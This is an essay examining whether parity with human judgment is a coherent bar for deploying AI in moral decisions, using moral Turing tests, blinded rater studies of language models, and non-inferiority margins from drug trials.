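# Whether "no worse than a human" is a coherent standard for AI moral judgment

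## The standard and the tests that express it

Some AI systems now make decisions with a moral side, or advise the people who make them. For example, a system might monitor an elderly woman who lives alone. One afternoon she sits in her chair for two hours without moving. She may be asleep, or she may have had a stroke. A month ago she told everyone that she hates being fussed over. The system can phone her daughter, call an ambulance or wait longer, and somebody could object to any of the three. A handbook chapter, *Artificial moral agents*, discusses a similar case and lists autonomy, privacy, physical health and the relatives' concerns as the values in conflict.

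Human carers face moral decisions all the time without first having to prove that they hold the correct theory of ethics, and they get some of those decisions wrong. A modest-sounding proposal, the human-level bar, would therefore let an AI system take on a moral task if its moral judgment is no worse than a human's. The evidence comes from a blinded comparison, in which raters compare an answer from the machine with one from a person without knowing which is which. The bar is attractive because philosophers have long argued about what makes acts right, and it seems to let a hospital or a regulator proceed before they finish. Whether it can do that depends on whether "no worse than a human" is a coherent standard.

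The standard applies to advice as well as decisions, and in practice the two are hard to separate. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, described early "ethical assistants" in medicine, including software that gave hospital staff risk figures for high-risk patients and a program that helped them obtain informed consent. Formally, the doctor still decided. But Wallach thought that doctors might grow uneasy about overruling a machine that handled ethical questions well, since lawyers could later read the computer's log, and predicted that people would come to rely on such systems as if they made the decisions themselves.

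### Turing's game and its moral versions

The idea of judging machines by comparing their answers with a person's goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator holds two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a computer that pretends to be a person, and has to say which is which. Turing proposed that a computer that misleads interrogators often enough can think. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, stresses that Turing took success as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play badly.

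Turing didn't specify how long a game should last or how many to play, and commentators still disagree about what counts as a pass. Some rely on his prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human. Proudfoot notes that in a 1952 version with a jury, Turing worried that jurors might call every hidden player a machine just to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled by one.

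The moral version came half a century later. Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, wanted to know whether a computer could apply ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's, and asked an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner, to join him. With Jason Zinser, they published *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* in 2000. Because people disagree about ethics, it is hard to tell whether such a machine has succeeded. They suggested a moral Turing test, which restricts Turing's game to conversation about morality. If interrogators can't pick out the machine more often than chance would allow, the machine is a moral agent by this criterion.

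Allen, Varner and Zinser then altered the test twice. Because talking about morality is different from acting morally, the interrogator in the next version reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant acts, one by a human and one by a machine, with every identifying clue removed. They saw that the machine might still give itself away by behaving better. If the monitoring system never forgot what the woman asked for and never lost patience at four in the morning, an interrogator could identify it for that reason, and it would fail. So they changed the interrogator's question to whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if the interrogators do not report it as responding less morally than the human. This is the comparative moral Turing test, and the human-level bar more or less turns its pass mark into a rule for using machines.

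In the moral Turing test, the experimenter knows which source is the machine and can check the interrogator's answer. In the comparative test, interrogators are asked which source is less moral, and there is no answer key. They have to rely on their own views of what morality requires, which brings back the disagreement the test was meant to avoid. Turing thought it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by something like a Gallup poll, but the comparative test comes fairly close to a poll on the meaning of "moral".

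The test's inventors had two doubts of their own about it. The first was that a machine can pass on the whole while doing some things that are worse than anything the human did, provided that its better acts make up for them. A stricter test could prevent this by requiring the machine to do no worse than the human in every pair of actions compared. The second doubt is harder to fix because it concerns the human side of the comparison. *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* (DeBaets, 2014) reports it as the worry that humans often act immorally, and in ways that we might not accept from our machines. A builder can leave greed, lust and revenge out of a machine, so it is unclear why we should settle for parity with agents who have all three.

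Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, go well beyond what Allen, Varner and Zinser asked for. Because a machine that merely passes for human may be as fallible as humans are, they move to a comparative test in which robots should outperform people. They describe its aim as finding out which agent is "unfailingly more moral". Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, have now run such tests, but they keep to the weaker condition that a machine passes if judges find its moral quality equal to the human's or greater. Two authors can therefore both endorse "the comparative test" when one means parity, which is what the human-level bar requires, and the other means superiority.

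Turing made a version of the case for parity in a 1947 lecture. He observed that when a mathematician blunders while trying out new methods, we readily overlook the blunders and give him another chance, while a machine "would probably be allowed no mercy", and he asked for "fair play" for the machine. Estrada (2018), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, builds on this passage to separate imitating humans from meeting the standards by which we judge humans, two ideas that the moral Turing test tends to blur. Under the second idea, a machine doesn't have to copy human mistakes, but it also isn't held to a stricter standard than a human for the same work. Estrada allows that we may want a stricter standard in some areas, such as the safety of driverless cars, and does not think that every double standard is unethical. Still, this kind of fairness is probably the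 best motive for the human-level bar, better than the belief that human judgment is good.

### What the raters are rating

"Moral judgment" covers at least three things that a test might score: the verdict on a case, the reasons for it, and the conduct that follows. Suppose an elderly woman isn't responding. The verdict might be to wait another twenty minutes and then phone her daughter. The reasons might be that she asked people not to fuss and often naps at this hour. The conduct is whether anyone actually phones. Each can be good while the others are bad. For example, "Wait, because old people are always asleep in the afternoon" may be the right verdict, but people who relied on that reason in every case would eventually leave someone to die.

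Thomas and Hussain (2023) point out in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that a person can be excellent at calling acts right or wrong and never help anyone. They object that neither the conversational test nor its successor measures conduct, since even the successor gives the interrogator only descriptions of acts. The objection seems fair against the conversational test, which a fluent psychopath could pass. It is weaker against the successor, because Allen, Varner and Zinser had in mind descriptions of things a human and a machine had actually done, and courts rely on descriptions too. The problem arises when a test replaces actual deeds with written opinions about imaginary ones. Aharoni and colleagues, for instance, asked their human and machine sources to explain why an act "is or is not wrong", which produces a verdict and reasons but no conduct.

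People tend to overlook that a human's written verdicts may well be better than the same human's behavior. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm borrow the computer scientist Drew McDermott's distinction between ethical reasoning, which is a kind of computation, and ethical decision-making, in which self-interest conflicts with what ethics requires. A care worker at the end of a double shift may know that she ought to check on an elderly woman but go home anyway, even though she would have given the right answer on paper. A machine whose verdicts are worse than a human's might therefore still match how that human behaves. "No worse than a human" can be a harder or an easier test, depending on whether the testers collect people's verdicts or their behavior.

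A utilitarian who looks only at consequences can ignore why an agent did the right thing, whereas for Aristotle and Kant, an agent's goodness depends in large part on its reasons. Philosophers therefore dispute whether any test of outward behavior can show that a machine acts morally, though *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends such a test as sufficient. For the human-level standard, the practical use of reasons matters more than this dispute. Someone who gets advice from a system can check its reasons and reject the advice, but if the system acts alone, people might not read its reasons until afterwards.

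Tests also differ in the question that raters answer. Raters can judge whether an option is permissible, even if nobody takes it, or how wrong somebody's act was, from a small lapse to an outrage. Philosophers mostly use "wrong" to mean "not permissible", so the two questions hardly differ in theory, but they do in a questionnaire. If phoning the daughter and waiting ten more minutes are both permissible, raters may still prefer one, so the "less moral" answer in a pair isn't necessarily wrong.

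Blame is a different kind of thing, because it falls on the agent. It depends on what the agent knew, what it intended and whether it could have done otherwise. Say the woman had in fact had a stroke. Given all the facts, the carer should have called an ambulance at once. Given what the carer could see, waiting may have been reasonable, and most people would then blame her little or not at all. With machines the two come apart further. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, remark that an autonomous system that causes harm in ignorance may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers may be at fault, and that this is poor protection for whoever gets hurt. It follows that the bar would be absurdly easy to meet if "no worse" meant "no more blameworthy". A machine that nobody can properly blame never deserves more blame than a person. (Raters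 may blame it all the same, but then the test has measured something about raters.)

### Three ways to be incoherent

Someone who calls the human-level bar incoherent might mean that it has no determinate content. A robot builder can't apply the standard "no slower than a human" until somebody names a distance and a runner. A good chess program wins games, as Allen and colleagues observe, but engineers have no comparably clear specification for good moral behavior. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, make a related point about ethical benchmarks, that once we speak of values, we have to say which values and whose. Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik surveyed the existing benchmarks and found no agreed standards for evaluating and comparing the ethical competence of machines. This kind of incoherence can be fixed, at least in principle, by specifying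 the terms of the comparison.

A more serious objection is that the parts of the standard conflict. Suppose people think a human carer may respect the woman's wish to be left alone, but a machine in the same position must call for help. A machine that makes the same choice as a good carer will then be judged more harshly, and it can avoid that judgment only by choosing differently. If "no worse" requires both the same quality of choice and the same treatment by the public, no machine can then meet both requirements. Defining the standard more precisely shows the conflict but doesn't resolve it, so somebody has to give up one of the requirements.

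Even if the bar is definite and consistent, a machine may meet it without giving us any reason to deploy it. If carers do no better than a coin toss on some class of cases, matching them is no reason to use the machine. The same is true if the test consisted of tidy paragraphs and the job consists of noisy sensor readings. Perhaps a logician wouldn't call this incoherence, but people offer the bar as a rule for deciding when to use a machine, and it fails as that rule if meeting it has no bearing on the decision.

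Which of these charges sticks depends on how the testers fill in the comparison. For the woman in the chair, they would have to settle at least the following:

- The comparator, meaning the person or group whose judgment the machine has to match: her daughter, an average adult, a trained nurse, a panel of nurses.
- The cases, and in what proportions. A hundred ordinary naps and one stroke make a different test from fifty of each.
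- What the raters see (verdict, reasons or conduct) and what they say about it (permissible, wrong, blameworthy, or just "less moral").
- The norms by which the raters judge each side, and whether these are the same norms.
- The rater panel itself, since old people, their children and nurses may not agree about fussing.
- The blinding, and how well it holds up if the machine's style gives it away.
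- The decision rule: how large a shortfall still counts as "no worse", and whether a good average can excuse a terrible single case.
- The step from the test to the flat, where the machine will meet cases that nobody wrote down in advance.

These choices are not independent. Raters who don't know that a machine wrote one of the answers can't hold it to a special norm for machines, even if they believe one exists. Blinding the raters therefore means judging machines and humans by the same norms.

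## What the blinded tests did and found

Allen, Varner and Zinser published their comparative test in 2000, but for more than twenty years nobody seems to have run it systematically on a machine. Aharoni and colleagues then ran it on GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. (A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue a piece of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.) They used about the simplest design available. Students and GPT-4 each judged ten short stories of bad behavior, giving a verdict and reasons in a paragraph, and ordinary American adults rated the answers.

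### GPT-4 against the pick of 68 students

In five of the ten stories, somebody breaks a moral rule. A man robs a passerby at gunpoint for drug money, someone hits a pizza boy, and someone shoots a dog. In the other five, people only break a convention, for example by wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with their fingers in a restaurant. Psychologists distinguish the two because most people think moral violations, such as hitting the pizza boy, are wrong whatever the authorities say, but conventional ones, such as wearing the T-shirt, are wrong only where custom forbids them.

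The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. Two trained judges then chose the best answers, which had to have at least 150 characters and at least one moral reason. The judges favored answers they agreed with and thought were good. For GPT-4, the researchers used its first answer to each story. GPT-4 wrote much more than the students by default, so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters. Its answers then averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students. The researchers corrected the grammar in both sets of answers and deleted phrases like "In my opinion", because almost every GPT-4 answer began that way.

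Comparing the best of the students' answers with the first of GPT-4's favors the humans, so low effort by some students can't explain GPT-4's result.

Aharoni and colleagues recruited the raters online to match US adults in age, gender and ethnicity. The abstract's figure of 299 counts everyone who finished the survey. Thirteen of them failed a question that checked their attention or comprehension, so the results come from the other 286. Each rater saw the same ten pairs of paragraphs, side by side and without labels, and was not told that a computer was involved. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous and which response they agreed with more, and they could always choose "no preference".

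On each question, a rater's score is the number of pairs in which they favored the human minus the number in which they favored GPT-4. It therefore runs from −10 (GPT-4 every time) to +10 (the human every time). The medians came out like this:

| Median score | Questions |
|---|---|
| −3 | more intelligent |
| −2 | more rational; agree with more |
| −1 | more trustworthy; more virtuous; a better person; fairer |
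| 0 | compassionate; emotional; biased |

Averaged over all ten questions, the median was −1.40. By the rule that Allen, Varner and Zinser set, GPT-4 passed.

Aharoni and colleagues call the effect large, which it is by the usual statistical convention (r = 0.64). But that figure reflects how consistently the raters leaned towards GPT-4, and most of them leaned only a little. The median score for virtue, the question closest to the one in the original test, was −1, which is what a rater would score by favoring GPT-4 in five pairs and the student in four. GPT-4's overall lead was bigger for the moral stories than for the conventional ones. The researchers think it may have given more impartial and nuanced reasons for the moral ones.

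All 286 raters read the same twenty paragraphs. That is enough raters to establish which of those paragraphs Americans prefer, but ten answers from GPT-4 and ten from students are small samples of what each might write. GPT-4 can answer differently if someone asks again or rewords the question, and Aharoni and colleagues recommend that future tests collect several answers to each question. The moral stories were also easy. Almost everyone agrees that robbing people at gunpoint is wrong, whereas sensible carers could disagree about the woman in the chair.

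### Raters could spot the machine once somebody mentioned it

After the ratings, the researchers asked the raters who they thought had written the paragraphs. The options were high school students, undergraduates, graduate students in philosophy and "some other source", which people could fill in. More than half (153) picked undergraduates, and only seven people, or 2.5%, suspected an AI. So the blinding held up well, although someone who had vaguely suspected a chatbot would probably still have picked undergraduates. Nearly everyone took both authors for people, which matters because the same choice can be judged differently depending on who made it.

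The researchers then told the raters that a chatbot had written one paragraph in each pair, and asked which one. They had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but 80.1% of the raters were right more than half the time, and the median rater identified the chatbot's paragraph in seven of the ten pairs. Raters did best on a story about trying on a shirt in a shop, where 82% picked out GPT-4, and worst on one about setting a fire, where 58% did. By the study's standard, 58% was not better than chance.

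GPT-4 therefore failed the moral Turing test and passed the comparative one, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had foreseen that a machine might. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gave itself away by being better than the students, but their data also fit a duller explanation. When they asked what had set the two kinds of paragraph apart, 70% of raters ticked word choice and 70% ticked length, against 48% for how rational the explanation was. (People gave these reasons after they knew about the chatbot, so some of them may be guesses about their own guesses.)

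Blinding raters would be harder now. The people in this panel rarely talked to chatbots, averaging 2.12 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people, nearly all of them university students, and 76% used AI chatbots at least a few times a week. Raters like that may well recognize a chatbot's writing before anyone mentions computers. If so, removing the labels is no longer enough to blind them, and testers would also have to disguise the prose.

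### An ethicist as the opponent

Most people would not take a moral problem to even the best undergraduates in an introductory course. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared a model with an expert ethicist, after first running a test similar to the earlier one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults in that first test rated moral explanations by other participants and by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model than GPT-4. They rated the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments slightly more often.

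The second study compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the New York Times. Nine hundred people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

This test is much better in some ways. Fifty dilemmas are a broader sample than ten, readers sent them in because they found them hard, and Appiah writes well. But he is the only human in the comparison. His columns are also public and widely read, so GPT-4o may have learned from some of them in training, perhaps including his answers to the letters in the test. And a newspaper columnist has to interest hundreds of thousands of people who didn't send in the letter, which is a somewhat different job from advising the person who did.

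The "more correct" ratings show only what the raters thought. Scientific American quoted a stronger claim from an early version of the paper, that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title uses the phrase "perceived moral expertise" instead, which is more accurate. The difference matters a great deal for the human-level standard. For example, a hospital may want a system whose moral judgment is no worse than a nurse's, but so far the evidence shows only what readers think of the system's advice.

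### Were the raters just rating the prose?

Warren, Nichols and colleagues (2025) replied to Aharoni and colleagues in *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (large language models), whose title states their objection. Liew and colleagues cite them for the idea that specialized vocabulary and other sophisticated language can predispose people to see an artificial agent as morally superior. Aharoni and a co-author, Eddy Nahmias, answered in the same journal.

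The robbery story shows how the objection would work. Both paragraphs call the robbery wrong and mention the harm to the victim and the drugs. The student writes that the man "hurt an innocent man" and that his intentions were wrong from the beginning. GPT-4's paragraph cites "the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" and adds that the robbery perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm. GPT-4's paragraph would get the better grade as an essay, but it is hard to find any insight about the robbery in it that the student's lacks. It names a right that the student leaves implicit, and "personal autonomy" is an odd concern to raise about a robbery at gunpoint.

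The pattern of the ratings also fits the objection. GPT-4's lead was largest for intelligence, followed by rationality, and smaller for virtue, and it had no lead for compassion. The scores would look roughly like this if raters noticed an educated voice and then guessed that the writer was probably also a decent person. Raters also agreed more with GPT-4, which could count against the objection if agreement depends on what a paragraph claims. But in a pair like the robbery, both paragraphs reach the same verdict, so agreeing more with one of them must be about the reasons or the wording.

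The styles differ enough to produce an effect. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* counted types of words in real and fake news articles and found that three language models used between 54% and 72% less informal language than human writers did. The students' paragraphs probably differed from GPT-4's in the same direction, though news is not moral advice. Liew and colleagues found a similar link between general impressions and moral ones when they asked people to imagine consulting a chatbot about a moral dilemma. Those who thought chatbots more likeable and more intelligent also thought them more moral. But the links with likeability and intelligence were both small, and since everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, some respondents who like chatbots may have given them high marks for everything.

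GPT-4 passes if it is no worse than the students, so it would still pass on content even if style explained its whole lead. The objection overturns the result only if style raised GPT-4's ratings by more than that lead, so that its reasons would have lost if worded as plainly as the students'. With a lead of 1.40 on a scale that goes up to 10, that could easily be true, but the ratings alone can't show whether it is. The objection is weaker against the study with Appiah, who writes for a living, although GPT-4o's lead there was also slight and writing can be polished in many ways.

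### Controls for style, and where they stop working

The easiest control is to make the AI and human answers look alike on the surface. Aharoni and colleagues did this in part, through their length cap and grammar corrections. They did not match the lengths exactly because they wanted GPT-4 to write roughly as it would for an ordinary user. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, went further and had one model shorten another's answers and add typos until they matched human ones. Raters then showed no preference for the AI in the most emotionally charged dilemmas, although even the unedited answers had only a slight and uncertain lead there.

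Matching length and spelling does not control for vocabulary. A stronger design would have GPT-4 write up the student's reasons and a student write up GPT-4's, then show raters these two paragraphs and the two originals, one at a time. Warren and colleagues would be right if the ratings depended on who did the writing, and the original result would stand if they depended on who supplied the reasons.

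Testers could also include bad reasons written in good prose. For example, a language model could write a graceful paragraph about dignity and the importance of rest, advising that the woman be left in her chair because old people are always asleep in the afternoon. If raters score it as highly as an equally graceful paragraph that mentions she hasn't moved for two hours, their ratings don't measure the quality of the reasons, and a machine could pass the test with terrible ones. This check takes little effort, and it would be useful even to someone who thinks the style objection is wrong.

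Swapping the prose works best if a given style adds about the same amount to a rating whatever the content, which may not be true. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Each first chatted with a chatbot about personal stress for twenty turns, or about six minutes. For some people the chatbot was warm and used emojis, and for others it was formal and efficient. Then they read a moral dilemma in which either lives were at stake or the harm was milder. The chatbot gave an answer that the researchers had written beforehand, either accepting harm to one person for a greater good or refusing to cause harm.

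People's judgments of a chatbot depended on whether its tone suited the case. Tone alone had little effect on how much moral feeling or moral agency (the ability to make deliberate choices and answer for them) they attributed to it. When the stakes were low, people tended to trust a warm chatbot more and to see it as more caring. When lives were at stake, they attributed more agency and feeling to a formal one, particularly if it recommended sacrificing one person to save more.

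The participants knew they were talking to a machine, and most were young, urban and well educated, so we can't infer from the experiment what blinded American raters would do. But if the pattern holds more widely, testers can't measure the effect of style once and subtract it from every score. A friendly voice might raise a system's scores on the small cases and lower them on the serious ones. Testers would have to use the voice the system will use in service, and report the serious cases separately.

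Test design also cannot fully separate style from content, because in moral writing the choice of words is often part of the claim. A writer takes a side by describing the daughter as "fussing" or as "checking on her mother". If an editor softens "you are being selfish" to "you may want to consider how she feels", the edit removes the accusation as well as the rudeness. Aharoni and colleagues similarly say that style and content may be hard to separate, since people use word choice to work out what a message means and therefore how good it is. They suggest collecting moral responses in a form other than language, such as illustrations. That would remove the prose, but a statement like "she asked us last month to leave her alone" would be hard to convey in a picture.

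How much style should count depends on what the system is for. If it decides by itself whether to call the ambulance, anything style adds to its score is error. If it advises the daughter, some of what gets called style is part of doing the job well. A nurse who told her "could be a stroke, could be nothing" and hung up would be giving accurate advice badly, and most people would consider that a minor moral failing. Testers should therefore leave the tact in an adviser's answers and remove only the polish that makes a bad reason sound like a good one.

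### Newer models

The main results so far all come from old models. OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with much stronger systems, and nobody seems to have repeated the full test on a 2026 model with blinded raters and some control for style. The old scores can't tell us how a newer model would do. The control for style matters because a stronger model may reason better, but it may also just write better, and ratings of its prose would rise in either case.

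Two papers from June 2026 come close in different ways. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and models dilemmas with two options and asked them for two kinds of alternative. A compromise keeps something that matters from each side, as when the system speaks to the woman through its loudspeaker and phones her daughter only if she doesn't reply. A reframing changes the problem, for instance by considering somebody the original options ignored or a longer stretch of time. The system might ask her tomorrow what she wants it to do whenever this happens. People who had graduate degrees or were studying for one wrote a pair of such alternatives for each of 164 dilemmas, and the main comparison was between these and alternatives from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5.

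The models' alternatives generally won, both in head-to-head preferences and in expert-based evaluations of their structure and ethics, though better-structured alternatives tended to be less practical. The instructions limited every alternative to about 25 words, which left both sides little room for eloquence, so style is a somewhat less likely explanation for this result than for GPT-4's win over the students.

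Choi and colleagues also had people choose what to do. Five participants per dilemma each picked one of four options: the original two, a compromise and a reframing. They picked one of the new options 60.4% of the time when humans had written them and 62.2% of the time when GPT-5 had. That small difference is a little surprising given the models' wins in the direct comparison. Models may write alternatives that look better next to a human's but aren't more appealing to act on. But the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the human options and GPT-5's belonged to different dilemmas and the researchers had first filtered GPT-5's.

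Fifteen language models faced the same choices and responded very differently from people. On average, they picked a new option 41.0% of the time when humans had written it and 82.0% of the time when GPT-5 had. The same caveat applies, but people showed almost no gap on the same two sets of dilemmas. This should worry anyone who plans to save money by having a language model do the rating.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, use language models as judges but remove most of the prose first. They start from MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should contain. Other researchers had scored models' essays against these checklists, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar objected that this compared essays with lists, so they had the models write checklists too. On a sample of 100 cases, the checklists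 from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 84% and 89% of what was in the philosophers' checklists, compared with only about 70% for the same models' essays.

Zhu and Lazar then looked for considerations that appeared on only one side, using the 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. Although this choice favored the philosophers, eleven models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. To compare points by meaning, Zhu and Lazar also put them into a standard form. For example, "Explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected" becomes "Does the response consider the stakeholders ...". This is probably the most thorough attempt so far to remove style from moral writing so that it can't sway raters.

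Fairly little remains after that treatment. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model whose essays scored far below those of the leading systems, produced lists that covered 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Either small models are far better at ethics than expected, or covering a checklist is easy, or the automated scoring is lenient. Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many considerations as possible, and that turning the list into a sound answer is a separate skill. For the woman in the chair, almost any model could now list the possible stroke, the likely nap, her dislike of fuss and her daughter's worry, but the carer still has to decide what to do about them.

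## What "no worse" means as a decision rule

A decision rule turns the ratings from a blinded comparison into a pass or a fail. Supporters of the human-level standard may have any of four rules in mind, and a machine can pass under one and fail under another on the same ratings.

### Four rules

In the simplest design, each rater reads one answer from the AI and one from a human and picks the more moral. The test estimates the share of pairs in which raters would pick the AI in the long run, with a 95% interval from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share. Let d be the share of pairs in which judges correctly identify the AI's answer, and let M be the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "no worse".

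| Rule | The AI passes if |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | d ≤ 50% |
| No difference detected | L ≤ 50% ≤ U |
| Non-inferior | L > 50% − M |
| Better | L > 50% |

A machine passes the moral Turing test if judges cannot tell its answers from a human's. As Allen, Varner and Zinser noted, a machine can therefore fail by behaving too well. If an AI gives the visibly better answer in 80% of pairs, and judges guess that the better answer is the machine's, it would have to make three in eight of its better answers worse than the human's to reduce the judges to chance. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4 failed this test but passed the comparative one, though judges may have recognized it by its style.

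Finding no statistically significant difference between an AI and humans doesn't show that they are equally good, though people can easily adopt "no difference detected" as their rule by accident. A small test will rarely find a difference even if there is one. If raters pick the AI in only three pairs out of ten, the confidence interval is so wide that it still includes 50%, and the AI passes. A developer with a mediocre system could improve its chances of passing by testing it less. Drug regulators ruled out this inference long ago. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, an international guideline published by Japan's regulator, the PMDA, calls it "inappropriate" to conclude non-inferiority from a non-significant difference.

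Requiring "better" has the opposite problem, because an AI exactly as good as the human would pass only about one time in forty, by luck. Testers could ignore the interval and pass any AI that raters pick at least half the time, which is close to what Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed, but an AI exactly as good as the human would then fail about half the time. Under the non-inferiority rule, testers avoid this by stating in advance how much worse than the human an AI may be, and passing it only if there is enough evidence to rule out anything worse.

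### One result, three verdicts

Suppose raters prefer the AI's answer in 47% of n independent pairs. The 95% interval is roughly 47% ± 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / n), and the verdict depends on n:

| Pairs | 95% interval | Difference detected? | 5-point margin (L > 45%) | 10-point margin (L > 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.2% to 56.8% | no | fails | fails |
| 400 | 42.1% to 51.9% | no | fails | passes |
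| 1,600 | 44.6% to 49.4% | yes, AI worse | fails | passes |

With 100 pairs, the testers detect no difference, but they can't rule out that raters would pick the AI only 38% of the time. With 400 pairs, they can rule that out. With 1,600 pairs, the AI is both significantly worse than the human and non-inferior to it. Both results can hold because the testers are now confident that there is a shortfall and that it is smaller than ten points. If raters kept picking the AI 47% of the time, it would also meet the 5-point margin after about 2,400 pairs.

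This arithmetic works only if the pairs are independent, so 40 raters who all judge the same ten pairs don't provide 400 independent pairs. A 10-point margin is also more generous than it sounds, because an AI can pass when the human wins almost three pairs for every two the AI wins. A preference share also measures how often the AI loses but not how badly, so it can hide the kind of terrible act that worried Allen, Varner and Zinser.

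### How drug trials set the margin

Non-inferiority testing comes from medicine, where it solves an ethical problem. If a drug already saves lives after a heart attack, researchers can't give patients a placebo to find out whether a new drug works, so they compare the new drug with the old one. The method appears in detail in the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance for companies from the US drug regulator. Write C for the effect of the old drug (the control) and T for the effect of the new one (the test drug). The trial starts from the assumption that the new drug is unacceptably worse and tries to refute it:

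- Null hypothesis: C − T ≥ M
- Alternative: C − T < M

The new drug succeeds if the upper limit of the 95% interval for C − T is below M.

Researchers choose M in two steps. They first estimate from past trials how much benefit the old drug has over a placebo, which the guidance calls M1. A new drug that might have lost all of M1 might not work at all. They then decide how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose, and this smaller number, M2, is usually the margin. For example, the FDA assessed reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, against the older drug streptokinase. Past trials suggested that streptokinase cut deaths after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, or by 2.1 at the cautious end of the estimate. Reteplase had to keep at least half of the 2.1, so its trial had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points over streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved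 the drug. The 2.1 was a statistical estimate, but halving it was a judgment that the acceptable risk was at most about ten extra deaths per thousand patients.

A test of moral judgment has no obvious M1, because nobody has measured how much better a nurse's advice is than a placebo's. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a design that would help, in which researchers add a placebo group as a third arm to check that the trial can detect a treatment that doesn't work. This is often unethical in medicine, but bad written answers harm nobody if only raters read them. The third arm could be the same well-written answers with bad reasons that would check whether raters are biased towards style. Unless raters clearly prefer the nurse's answers to those, matching the nurse is not evidence that an AI's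 moral judgment is good.

Careless testing also makes it easier to pass. In a trial that aims to show that one drug is better, sloppy work tends to hide the difference, so the company has a reason to be careful. The FDA warns that in a non-inferiority trial, the same sloppiness can produce a false success. Suppose attentive raters would pick an AI only 35% of the time, which fails the 10-point margin. If half the raters click at random, the expected share rises to 42.5%, and an AI with that score would pass in a test with 2,000 pairs.

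Money also affects the margin, because a tighter margin needs a bigger test. The FDA observes that large heart trials seldom require a new drug to keep more than half of the old one's benefit, even where a stricter requirement might be clinically reasonable, because the trials would become impossibly large. According to *Through the looking glass*, an article on non-inferiority methods, some investigators work out what size of trial they can afford and justify the margin afterwards. The European Medicines Agency rejects this practice and says that researchers in that position should admit that they can't show what they wanted to. Testers of moral advice have less reason to accept a loose margin, because recruiting raters costs much less than recruiting heart patients. If the AI is truly level with the human, the test needs about 785 pairs for an 80% chance of meeting a 5-point margin, and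 about 4,900 for a 2-point margin.

### Acceptable to whom?

In *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025) say that non-inferiority trials should be called "acceptable-inferiority trials", and ask to whom the inferiority is acceptable. Some of them advise on a trial that compares heart patients who have an implanted defibrillator with patients who have only drugs. They estimate that the trial would accept an annual death rate of up to roughly 5.26% without the device, compared with about 4.75% with it. In exchange, patients avoid an operation and complications such as infected wires.

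Garattini and Bertele argued in the *Lancet* that non-inferiority trials are always unethical, because patients risk harm without any prospect of a better main outcome. The usual reply is that patients trade a small possible loss for something else they want, such as fewer side effects. Willems and colleagues accept this reply only if the other benefits are proven and large enough for the participants. They consider a trial unjustifiable if its only rationale is that proving superiority would be too hard.

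In the case of the woman in the chair, the reply is good if the system judges slightly worse than a nurse but is available at four in the morning, when no nurse would be there. The reply is much weaker if the system replaces a nurse who would have been there and the care company keeps the savings. The ratings could be identical in both cases, so they can't determine what margin is fair.

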